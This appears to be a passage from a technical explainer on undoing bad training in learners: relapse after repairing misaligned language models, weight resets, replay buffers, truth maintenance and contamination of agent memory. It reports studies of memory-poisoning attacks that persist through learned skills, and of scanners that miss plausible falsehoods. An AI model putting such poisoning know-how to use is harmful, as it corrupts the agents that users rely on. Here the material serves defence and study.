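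Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why both repair and relapse are quick. Fine-tuning pulls a model towards the new data, but there is also a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest version of the theory,

rebound = b × narrowness of bad answers − g × narrowness of good answers

where g and b are the model's chances of giving a good or a bad answer. A positive result pushes it towards good answers and a negative one towards bad answers. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, so it is 1 if the model always chooses the same word and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten.

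Suppose bad training leaves a model with b = 0.8, and narrowness is 0.5 for bad answers and 0.1 for good ones. The rebound is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, which helps the repair. If the repair raises g to 0.98 and the narrowness values stay the same, the rebound becomes 0.01 − 0.098, or about −0.09, a slight pull back towards bad answers. If repetitive repair examples also raised the narrowness of good answers to 0.5, the pull would be −0.48, more than five times as strong.

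This suggests repairing a model with varied examples. In the researchers' experiments on ordinary safety training, models that had learned safe behaviour from repetitive examples lost it faster. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in a language model, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. The experiments also used only fine-tuning, on base models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

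*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reported the best evidence that a repair might last, but that evidence depended on a difference in answer length. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again, and most of the repair's apparent speed disappeared. Wang and colleagues' quick repair may need the same check, although Askin and colleagues also found repair easy with different data.

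Broader training may produce more durable behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI's models well beyond the subjects used in training, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a model that first learned bad habits and then had them corrected.

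For now, the evidence for relapse is stronger, so a developer who expects more bad data has a reason to prefer rollback, even when a few hundred good examples would restore normal test scores. A checkpoint saved before the model first trained on bad data can still be corrupted by such data, but it doesn't have the head start that Huang and colleagues found in repaired models.

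## Restarting a learner while keeping its experience

The misaligned models that relapsed within a few steps had evidently kept some trace of their bad training. Huang and colleagues saw the same effect with harmless material, using positive and negative film reviews instead of good and bad answers. Other networks never reach normal accuracy after a bad start, even with as much good data as a healthy network would need. The keeper may then have to reset the weights, but can often keep the data that the learner has collected.

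### Sharp images after blurred ones

Cataracts in infancy can permanently weaken a child's eyesight if doctors remove them too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in neural networks. They trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. At first they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then switched to sharp images for 160 epochs, or passes through the training data. A comparison network trained only on sharp images, also for 160 epochs.

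If the blur ended early enough, the impaired network caught up. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished with a much higher error rate than the unimpaired network, up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and had little or no effect much later.

Networks recovered quickly and almost completely after early training on upside-down images or with labels shuffled between classes (for instance, every cat labelled "truck"). Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs.

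Achille and colleagues explain this by what the network learns in each case. It learns nothing about real images from noise, but from blurred images it learns, falsely, that images have no fine detail. A network trained on blurred images for too long never developed filters for fine detail in its first layer. A network trained on upside-down images or shuffled labels still has to detect edges and textures, and it can use that ability later.

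This suggests that wrong labels are fairly easy to correct if the learner can still tell the objects apart. If the careless supplier had swapped "edible" and "poisonous" on every mushroom, the learner would probably have recovered soon after the labels improved. But in the crate from day 30, death caps and field mushrooms had the same label. A learner with no reason to distinguish them might never develop the features that separate them, such as sensitivity to gill colour.

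*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similar damage in networks with two inputs. Networks that had one input blurred early in training never learned to combine the two as well as they could have, even after receiving clean pairs.

The damage may be less permanent than these results suggest. Developers often lower the learning rate (the step size) during training. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch. After 100 epochs, such a rate is about 5% of its initial value (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the network can change only slowly by the time it sees sharp images. When Pawlak reset the rate to its initial value at that point, the gap in accuracy almost closed.

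Achille and colleagues rejected the falling learning rate as the explanation because the damage also occurred when the learning rate was constant. But that constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so their test doesn't rule out a low learning rate as the cause.

Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes, which is closer to corrupting a category. The network often mistook images from the unaffected classes for members of the affected ones. This damage was harder to notice because overall accuracy could stay high. Raising the learning rate also did less to repair it.

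### An agent that couldn't learn from its own records

In the blur experiments, the researchers supplied good data after the bad start. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data by acting, so a bad start can also worsen the data it collects later.

Many such agents store their experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the agent's action, the reward and the situation that followed. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer, so it can learn from the same experience many times. It draws older experiences more often because they have been in the buffer longer. If an agent draws one entry after every step, then over 1,000 steps it draws the first entry about 7.5 times on average and the 500th about 0.7 times.

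Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the robot had collected 100 experiences, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone, then let it train normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new experiences. They call this the primacy bias, a tendency to learn the details of early experiences so closely that it harms later learning.

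An agent like this could keep failing for two reasons. It moves badly, so it may collect only records of bad movement, from which no agent could learn to run. Or the records may be good enough, but the agent can't learn from them.

To find out, the researchers trained another agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. This was much milder overtraining, but the agent still performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same design and settings but random initial weights. The new agent improved quickly and performed nearly as well as possible.

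The buffer must have contained the information needed to run well, because the new agent learned so quickly from it. Both agents had the same records and the same learning procedure, so the difference must lie in what the first agent carried over from its earlier training, which includes its weights and optimizer state. In a separate test on four tasks, resetting the optimizer state alone had almost no effect, so the fault was in the weights.

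The early data may still have helped cause the fault. The first agent had trained heavily on a small buffer that gradually grew, while the new agent had a large and varied buffer from its first update. The same experiences can harm an agent that has little else to learn from but be useful as a small part of a larger collection. The comparison locates the current fault well enough to choose a repair, but it doesn't identify the root cause.

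### Resetting the weights on a schedule

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to periodically give some or all of the network's layers new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. They tried this with three learning algorithms. The table gives scores averaged over the middle half of the results. For the Atari video games, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
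|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Resets raised the scores by about 26%, 31% and 34%. The best number of layers to reset depended on the task. In the Atari games, resetting the whole network noticeably reduced performance. The researchers think this is because much of what an agent learns in these games is how to interpret the screen, and the earlier layers hold that knowledge. The SAC agents received measurements of the robot's state instead of images, so they had less to relearn after a reset.

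Resets help most when an agent trains many times on each experience. They raised the SAC score from 301 to 651 with 32 updates per step, and from 39 to 520 with 256 updates. With one update per step, the score was lower with resets (401) than without them (500), although the margins of error overlap. Resetting a healthy learner may therefore reduce its performance.

Performance also collapses for a while after each reset. On one task where the agent had already been doing well, it recovered within a few thousand steps. On harder tasks, it often exceeded its previous level. The replay buffer makes this quick recovery possible. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

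A brief collapse in performance is harmless in a simulation but may not be in a system that people depend on. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new layers on the stored data before the agent acts again, or blending the actions of the old and new agents for a time. An operator could also keep the old learner in service while its replacement trains, unless the old learner's errors are dangerous.

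A standard penalty on large weights, a gentler measure than resetting, failed to rescue the agent that had trained 100,000 times on its first experiences, at all 11 strengths the researchers tried. Resets worked about as well when they restored the layers' original random values as when they drew new ones, so the problem was not bad luck with the initial weights.

A keeper who resets the learner on a schedule doesn't have to know what went wrong or when, but she does need the stored data to be sound. The mushroom learner's records contain the 40 wrong labels from day 30, so a network with new weights would probably learn the ring rule again, as in the retraining experiments where some bad data remained.

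### Replacing the stored examples instead

Sometimes the weights are sound and the stored data is the problem. If the appearance of a class changes, a classifier that uses replay keeps training on examples of the old appearance. Adaptive Memory Realignment, a method from Ashrafee and colleagues, replaces these outdated examples and keeps the weights, which is the reverse of a reset.

In their tests, a network learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, or CIFAR-100 ten at a time. At certain points the researchers scrambled the images of classes the network had already learned, and from then on it had to recognise the scrambled versions. They compared realignment with full relearning, which trains the network from scratch on a complete set of newly labelled images. The table shows final accuracy averaged over five replay methods.

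| Dataset and number of changes | Stored examples | New labels per class, realignment and relearning | No adaptation | Realignment | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 500 | 125 and 5,000 | 35.6% | 56.7% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one | 5,000 | 1,250 and 5,000 | 46.9% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10, two | 5,000 | 1,250 and 5,000 | 34.8% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, four | 500 | 10 and 500 | 9.3% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
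| CIFAR-100, four | 5,000 | 100 and 500 | 11.0% | 23.5% | 24.3% |

With 5,000 stored examples, realignment was more accurate than full relearning or within a percentage point of it, using a quarter or a fifth of the labels. With 500, it needed only a fortieth or a fiftieth of the labels but was about four points less accurate.

A larger store made outdated examples more harmful. If nobody updated the store, one change lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 points with 500 stored examples and about 20 points with 5,000. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small store forgets more, including outdated information.

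Realignment can also lower accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a store of 500 examples was too small for several of the replay methods to recover. With one of them, accuracy after two changes was 10.7% without realignment and 7.3% with it.

Results on natural changes were mixed. The researchers trained networks on photographs from about 2004 and 2005, then tested them on photographs of the same kinds of things taken from about 2012 to 2014. Their original detector detected only about half of the changes, so they switched to one that compares a network's internal features. Realignment then did better than full relearning under one replay method (51.5% to 47.5%), equally well under a second, and worse under a third (53.0% to 59.3%).

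In the CIFAR tests, networks that kept their old weights recovered well after training on the right examples, so the old weights can't have been the main obstacle. The comparison with full relearning is less informative on this point, because relearning changes the weights and uses far more new data.

### Testing the weights and the data separately

Nikishin and colleagues changed the weights and kept the data, while Ashrafee and colleagues' method does the opposite. A keeper who doesn't know whether the weights or the data are at fault can combine the two comparisons by training four learners, one for each pairing of old or new weights with old or cleaned data. She then tests all four on examples whose labels she trusts. For the mushroom learner, those examples have to include death caps.

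The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Where the fault is | Old weights, old data | Old weights, cleaned data | New weights, old data | New weights, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | 60% | 63% | 90% | 92% |
| In the data | 60% | 91% | 61% | 92% |
| In both, and either is enough to cause the failure | 60% | 63% | 61% | 92% |
| In the combination, and neither is enough alone | 60% | 91% | 90% | 92% |
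| Elsewhere, or in bad data that the cleaning missed | 60% | 61% | 60% | 62% |

In the first row, the keeper should reset the weights and keep her records. In the second, she should clean the records and can probably keep the weights. In the third, she needs to do both repairs. In the fourth, either repair works, so she can choose the one that takes fewer resources. Engineers had the same choice with the loss spikes, which they could stop by changing either the data or the model's state.

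A simple sum distinguishes the third and fourth rows from the first two:

extra gain from combining the repairs = gain from both − gain from new weights alone − gain from cleaned data alone

This is close to zero in the first two rows and 32 − 1 − 3 = 28 points in the third. In the fourth it is 32 − 30 − 31 = −29 points, because each repair makes the other nearly unnecessary.

None of the studies described here ran the complete test. Nikishin and colleagues compared old and new weights on old data, and Achille and colleagues compared them on clean data. Ashrafee and colleagues came closest, but they did not train new weights on the outdated store.

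The test is fair only if the learners differ in nothing else. Pawlak's results show why the keeper should give old and new weights the same initial learning rate. Otherwise the old weights may do badly only because they change too slowly. She should also repeat each run if she can, since a gap of two or three points may be due to chance.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the old weights are as good as new ones, because a repaired learner may still relapse quickly. The operator could test for this by training copies of the successful learners on a few of the bad examples and comparing how quickly they get worse.

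### When the test fails or costs too much

If the weights and the data are both bad, someone who tries one repair at a time may wrongly rule out both. Of the four learners, only the one with both new weights and cleaned data can reveal the problem, and only if the cleaning was thorough. If enough bad labels remain, all four will fail, just as they would if the fault were something else, such as a poor network design or a lack of necessary examples in the data.

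The other difficulty is training time. By the figures in the keeper's cost rule, each run from new weights takes 90 days, so the two runs together take 180. Restarting once on cleaned data takes 90 days and is the most likely of the four options to work. The complete test is worth the extra time only if she needs to know the cause, for instance to decide whether she can trust the rest of her records.

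An engineer can reduce the amount of retraining by first training from the old weights on cleaned data. If that restores normal accuracy and the learner doesn't relapse easily, she doesn't need to restart it. Otherwise, she can restart with new weights on the cleaned data. She may then never learn whether the cleaning was necessary, but she will have a working learner.

Running the test on a smaller network would take less compute, but the result could mislead her. Achille and colleagues found that training on blurred images early on did more lasting harm to deeper networks, so a small copy might recover from a bad start even if the full-sized learner would not.

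### Partial resets in language models

Training a large language model from random weights even once may be too expensive, so researchers have tried resets that keep most of what the model has learned.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, first tested whether language models can suffer from the primacy bias. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to prefer better answers to mathematics problems. One copy trained normally, while another first trained 200 times on a single small batch. That second copy had not recovered in mathematics even after training on all the remaining data. The extensive earlier training that had made it a capable language model did not protect it.

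Their remedy moves every weight part of the way back to its value before this stage of training:

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × initial weight

If a weight has moved from 1.0 to 1.8 and α is 0.75, the reset puts it at 1.6. The model trains on each batch of problems several times, with a reset each time. The training data is a changing mix of original answers and new ones the model has generated. With four rounds per batch, the share of original answers falls from 87.5% to 50%.

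Liu and colleagues report better results on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The method also changes the data and the training objective, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the resets alone. The "initial" weights are the ones the language model had before this training, not random ones, so the reset is a partial rollback and can't remove an error the model had learned before this training began.

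Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, try to restore a network's ability to learn while changing its weights as little as possible. For each weight matrix W, they look for the closest matrix that treats all directions in its input equally, neither amplifying some nor suppressing others. The solution is

new W = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

For example, suppose W multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.1. After the reset, W multiplies both by 1, so the network can again learn from the second input, which it had almost stopped using. An approximate version of the calculation adds less than 1% to training time. The method outperformed both ordinary continued training and earlier reset methods in tests on images, video games, simulated robots and a small language model with about 100 million weights.

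Like Nikishin and colleagues, they assume that the learner still has its old data. But their method is designed to preserve what the weights have learned, and it cannot distinguish a correct rule from a corrupted one. It might make the ring rule easier to overwrite with good examples, but probably would not remove the rule by itself.

Old weights can also learn poorly even if they were never trained on bad data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent words) on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. After enough training, models of every size became worse at learning it. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before it began. The decline also occurred when the mix of languages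 stayed the same throughout training.

This complicates the comparison of old and new weights. If a learner does better with new weights, the old ones may contain a wrong lesson or may have been trained for too long. Telling these apart requires a third set of weights, trained for as long as the old ones but only on good data, which nobody has for most large models.

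## Learners that record the reasons for their beliefs

A neural network's weights don't show which lessons depend on a bad one, so the people maintaining it have to find out by experiment. Some other programs record these dependencies as they learn. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. When one belief turns out to be wrong, the program can look up which others depended on it.

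### Withdrawing one assumption

De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) briefly describes Doyle's truth maintenance system and proposes a successor. In Doyle's design, a problem solver draws conclusions, and the system records each one with its justification, a list of the beliefs it followed from. A belief can have several justifications. It is "in", or currently held, if at least one is valid, and "out" otherwise.

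A justification can also name beliefs that have to be out, so the program can hold an assumption until there is evidence against it. The mushroom keeper could enter "the labels on the day-30 crate are correct" on the condition that "someone has found errors in those labels" is out.

Suppose her learner were a program of this kind, with these six beliefs:

| Belief | Justification | After someone finds errors in the labels |
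|---|---|---|
| 1. The labels on the day-30 crate are correct | Assumed unless someone finds errors | Out |
| 2. A ring on the stem means "edible" | 1 | Out |
| 3. Ringed mushrooms with white gills are edible | 2 | Out |
| 4. Ringed mushrooms with white gills are fit for the soup mix | 3 | Out |
| 5. Ringed mushrooms with brown gills are edible | 2, or separately 6 | In |
| 6. An expert identified the ones with brown gills as field mushrooms | Entered directly | In |

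When belief 1 goes out, beliefs 2, 3 and 4 each lose their only justification and go out too. Belief 5 loses one of its two justifications and stays. If the expert came on day 50, a rollback to the day-20 checkpoint would remove beliefs 5 and 6 along with the mistakes.

When a belief is out, the program has stopped holding it but has not concluded that it is false. The program no longer holds that the white-gilled mushrooms are edible, but it doesn't hold that they are poisonous either. It also stores the old beliefs and their justifications, so if the errors turn out to concern a different crate, it can restore beliefs 1 to 4 without working them out again.

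Doyle's program does not keep beliefs that support only each other. Suppose it had also recorded that white-gilled mushrooms are edible because they are on the list for the soup mix. Once belief 1 was removed, beliefs 3 and 4 would have only each other as support, so the program would withdraw both. A neural network that trains on its own outputs has no built-in safeguard against this kind of circular support.

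### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

In the table, the keeper already knows which assumption is wrong, but usually she knows only that something has failed. For instance, a customer falls ill even though the program lists the soup as safe.

Doyle's program traces a contradiction back through the justifications to the assumptions behind it, and picks one as the culprit. The program holds that assumption only while certain other beliefs are not believed, so it removes the culprit by adding a justification for one of those beliefs, such as "someone has found errors in those labels". The new justification depends on the other assumptions, so the program rejects the labels only while it still accepts the rest. Doyle (1977) calls this method dependency-directed backtracking in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*.

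The older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, whether or not it had anything to do with the failure. An engineer who works back through a chain of checkpoints does much the same. De Kleer compares the two methods on a small problem in which a program has to choose 0 or 1 for each of x, y and z, and each choice requires a long calculation. Testing all eight combinations separately takes 24 long calculations. Chronological backtracking takes

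2 for x + 4 for y + 8 for z = 14

because it discards its results for y and z whenever it changes an earlier choice. A program that keeps its results and their dependencies needs only 6, one for each value of each variable. It also records which choices failed together. If y = 0 and z = 0 contradict each other whatever x is, it never tries that pair again.

The program may still blame the wrong assumption. As de Kleer notes, it guarantees only that its remaining beliefs don't contradict one another.

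### Comparing explanations side by side

De Kleer's own system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let L be the assumption that the day-30 labels are correct, and E the assumption that the expert was right. Beliefs 2, 3 and 4 have the label {L}. Belief 5 has two sets in its label, {L} and {E}, because either assumption is enough.

Suppose the program also concludes that the brown-gilled mushrooms are good for drying, on the assumption D that the drying oven is hot enough. It forms the label of this new conclusion by adding D to each set in the label of belief 5, which gives {L, D} and {E, D}. If the keeper finds that L is wrong, the program removes every set that contains L. It still holds the conclusion about drying, because {E, D} remains.

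Before the keeper decides whether to distrust the crate, she can also use the labels to see what she would lose, which is every belief that has L in all of its sets. Doyle's program holds only one consistent collection of beliefs at a time, so it has to switch between two explanations to compare them, which is slow. If L and E contradicted each other, Doyle's program would work with only one of them, while De Kleer's system could keep drawing conclusions from each and reject only those that need both.

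Some users of the older systems saved snapshots of the whole collection and restored them later, which amounts to a rollback. De Kleer objects that this gives up much of the benefit of recording dependencies, because what the program learns after restoring one snapshot does not readily carry over to another.

### What a failed prediction shows

Neither program can tell from a single failure which assumption is at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906. A prediction depends on the hypothesis under test, the instruments and other theories, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951, and it is now known as the Duhem-Quine problem. If the soup is safe whenever A, B and C are all true, and a customer falls ill from it, then at least one of the three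 is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

Several failures can narrow the choice, however, and Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gives an exact method for narrowing it. The method starts from a list of components and a description of how each one behaves when it works. A conflict set is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would make the observations consistent with the description, assuming all the other components work. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set.

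The components can also be assumptions. Suppose the keeper buys from two suppliers and uses a scanner to copy their labels into her records. She assumes that

- A: the first supplier's labels were correct
- B: the scanner copied the labels correctly
- C: the second supplier's labels were correct.

The records list a mushroom from the first supplier as edible, but a customer who eats it falls ill, so A and B can't both be true. The same happens with a mushroom from the second supplier, so B and C can't both be true. The conflict sets are {A, B} and {B, C}.

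A diagnosis has to include A or B to explain the first illness, and B or C to explain the second. B explains both, so {B} is a diagnosis. {A, B} isn't minimal, because B is enough without A. But {A, C} is minimal, because removing either one would leave an illness unexplained. So either the scanner failed or both suppliers made mistakes.

If each assumption has an independent 5% chance of being false, a faulty scanner with two good suppliers is 19 times as likely as a working scanner with two bad suppliers (0.95/0.05). The ratio is smaller if the suppliers might have used the same faulty field guide.

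The keeper can separate the two diagnoses by scanning a sheet of labels that she has already checked, provided that the scanner hasn't changed in the meantime. Checking the first supplier's original labels is less reliable as a way to separate them:

| Test | Result | Diagnoses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a sheet of known labels | The scanner makes mistakes | {B} |
| Scan a sheet of known labels | The scanner works | {A, C} |
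| Check the first supplier's original labels | They are correct | {B} |
| Check the first supplier's original labels | They are wrong | {A, C} and {A, B} |

The last result creates a new diagnosis. Once the keeper knows that A is false, {B} no longer explains everything she has seen, but a broken scanner could still explain the second illness. Even if the scanner is broken, the suppliers' labels could also be wrong, because a diagnosis includes only the faults needed to explain the observations.

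Reiter gives an example in which one measurement overturns every diagnosis. Three multipliers should each calculate 3 × 2 = 6. One adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and another sums those of multipliers 2 and 3. Both adders should give 12, but the first gives 10 and the second gives 12. The fault could be in multiplier 1 or the first adder alone, or in multiplier 2 together with either multiplier 3 or the second adder. An engineer then measures the output of multiplier 2 and finds 5. If multiplier 2 were the only faulty part, both adders would give 11. So multiplier 1 or the first adder must also be faulty, and so must multiplier 3 or the second adder. Four new diagnoses with three faults each therefore replace the original four.

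The method also depends on a complete list of what might fail. Reiter acknowledges that his theory can't handle bridge faults, which are unintended connections between parts of a circuit, because they aren't on the list. Anthropic's search through the training of Claude Mythos 5 had a similar limit, since it could not find environments the company had left out.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

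An AI agent built on a language model can learn without changing its weights by saving its solutions and reading the most similar ones before each new task. The agent's operator can read and delete individual entries, but the agent may already have copied a mistake from one entry into others.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, using the small model GPT-4o-mini for most experiments. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for adding to its store.

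| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every solution was worse than adding nothing, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strictest rule worked best, but it simulates a human reviewer who always knows the right answer, and few agents in ordinary use would have such a reviewer.

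The agents tended to follow their examples closely. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new solution resembled the stored solution. Larger models showed the same pattern.

To measure the effect of errors in the store, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same examples for each task, but replaced every stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, so the stored errors had been causing some of its failures. The gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent had added every solution, or every solution that a language model approved. Under the strictest rule for adding solutions, the gap narrowed and disappeared after about 2,000 tasks. In another test, the researchers added random errors to the initial examples. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to its store.

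The researchers also tried deleting an example if it had been used in at least five tasks and those tasks had gone badly on average. When they judged success by the known answers, this raised the success rates under the strictest rule to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When a language model judged success instead, for both adding and deleting examples, the rate for network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Good examples can be deleted when the model misjudges their results.

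This kind of deletion doesn't use information about where an example came from. If the agent has already copied one bad solution into ten others, each copy has to do badly in its own five tasks before the rule removes it, and the agent may copy it again in the meantime.

### Deleting the first bad note

Some agents also write general rules, summaries and small programs from their experience. Suppose the mushroom keeper has such an agent, and on day 30 it notes that ringed mushrooms are edible. It later uses this note to write a recipe for the soup mix and a program that sorts deliveries. If the keeper deletes the note, the recipe and the program still contain the rule. The agent may run the program, see ringed mushrooms in the "edible" bin and write the same note again.

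In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle "error reproduction". They propose storing only what the agent did and what happened, then working out fresh guidance for each task. In their tests, this method had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs and used the fewest language model calls on average. Like the resets that Nikishin and colleagues tested, it keeps the learner's experience and discards what the learner has inferred, so it too depends on the stored experience being sound.

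Attackers can exploit notes that outlast their source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study of attacks that worked through a skill the agent had learned from poisoned records. In that study, 80.0% of the attacks persisted after the records were gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, lists places where a deleted fact may remain, including logs, summaries, cached prompts and learned skills. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can return from summaries, search indexes or copies after a cleanup that seemed to work.

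Rolling back the whole store would remove good notes too. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that a saved version also doesn't show which items depended on the bad source. Deleting everything derived from that source could remove items that have separate support, as belief 5 did.

In the paper's experiments, an agent had built a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. After the researchers withdrew a source, one kind of cleanup reduced the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%. In a second test, the same cleanup made no difference, because the damage was in links and summaries derived from the facts rather than in the facts themselves.

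To find these derived items, the agent has to save the exact version of everything it used to write each one and keep alternative reasons separate. If the record for belief 5 just lists beliefs 2 and 6, nobody can tell whether belief 5 needs both or only one, so a cautious maintainer will delete it when either is withdrawn. *Keep Your Receipts* proposes storing these records while the agent builds the graph. The program could then process a withdrawal in 1 to 21 milliseconds on a graph of 24,381 items, without calling a language model.

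*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memories, tests whether records of origin help with recovery. The researchers planted 30 bad entries in a store and scored each method of repair as follows:

score = harmonic mean(bad entries removed, useful content kept) × resistance to the errors' return

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A method that removed 90% of the bad entries, kept 60% of the useful content and scored 0.8 for resistance would get 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.58. Tools that scan entries for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because they look for hidden commands and leaked secrets, not for plausible falsehoods. Using each entry's recorded origin was the most effective approach the researchers measured, but they developed both the format and the test, so this result needs independent confirmation.

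A learner can stop using a note without erasing it. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language, keeps outdated records because they may still correctly answer questions about the past. For example, a mushroom keeper investigating the illness on day 90 would want to know what her agent believed on day 60.

A possible dependency doesn't always justify withdrawing a belief. *TRACE* (2026) first searches broadly for notes that new information might affect, then checks each one against the original observations. In its example, a conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination.

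### The costs of keeping reasons

Even a program with perfect records may need a lot of computation to use them. De Kleer notes that Doyle's program can need a surprising amount of computation to find a consistent set of beliefs, accepting and withdrawing some of them many times along the way. De Kleer's own system avoids much of this work, but n assumptions have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 assumptions. The system usually has to store only a small fraction of these, but the labels can still become very large.

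The number of diagnoses can also grow quickly. If ten failures each implicate three assumptions, and no assumption appears in more than one failure, there are

3¹⁰ = 59,049 diagnoses

Reiter's method lists the smallest diagnoses first, so a keeper can often ignore the larger ones. This doesn't help here, because every diagnosis has ten members. The cause is much easier to find when the failures overlap, as they did for the keeper's scanner.

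For agents, a more basic problem is that the recorded reasons may be wrong. In Doyle's design, the problem solver reports each step of its reasoning, so the program receives the justifications directly. *Keep Your Receipts* notes that a language model doesn't produce such a record, and that running it again can't recover one. *PACMI* therefore has a language model infer how new evidence bears on old memories. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract justifications from conversations, but the model sees only part of the store.

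A simpler method is to log everything the agent read before writing a note. According to *MemShift* (2026), such a log only approximates what the note depends on. The agent may have read ten notes and used two, or relied on something it learned in training. The keeper may therefore withdraw a good note because of an unnecessary log entry, or leave a bad note in use because an entry is missing.

Missing links matter more in long chains. If the agent records each real dependency with a probability of 95%, the chance that the keeper can follow a chain of five links back to its source is

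0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so she would lose the trail in nearly a quarter of such cases. Summaries that leave out their sources break the chain completely, as *Always-On Agents* points out. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards is not a reliable substitute, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

The closest thing to a record of reasons for a neural network's weights is a log of the data used in each update. This log doesn't show what the model learned from a particular example, and influence functions can only estimate this afterwards.

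An agent that keeps careful notes still reads them with a model that stores what it learns in its weights. If its developers have trained that model on transcripts from the weeks when a bad note was in use, withdrawing the note will not undo the training. Whoever maintains the notes can find and withdraw every note derived from the bad one, but the weights will stay the same.
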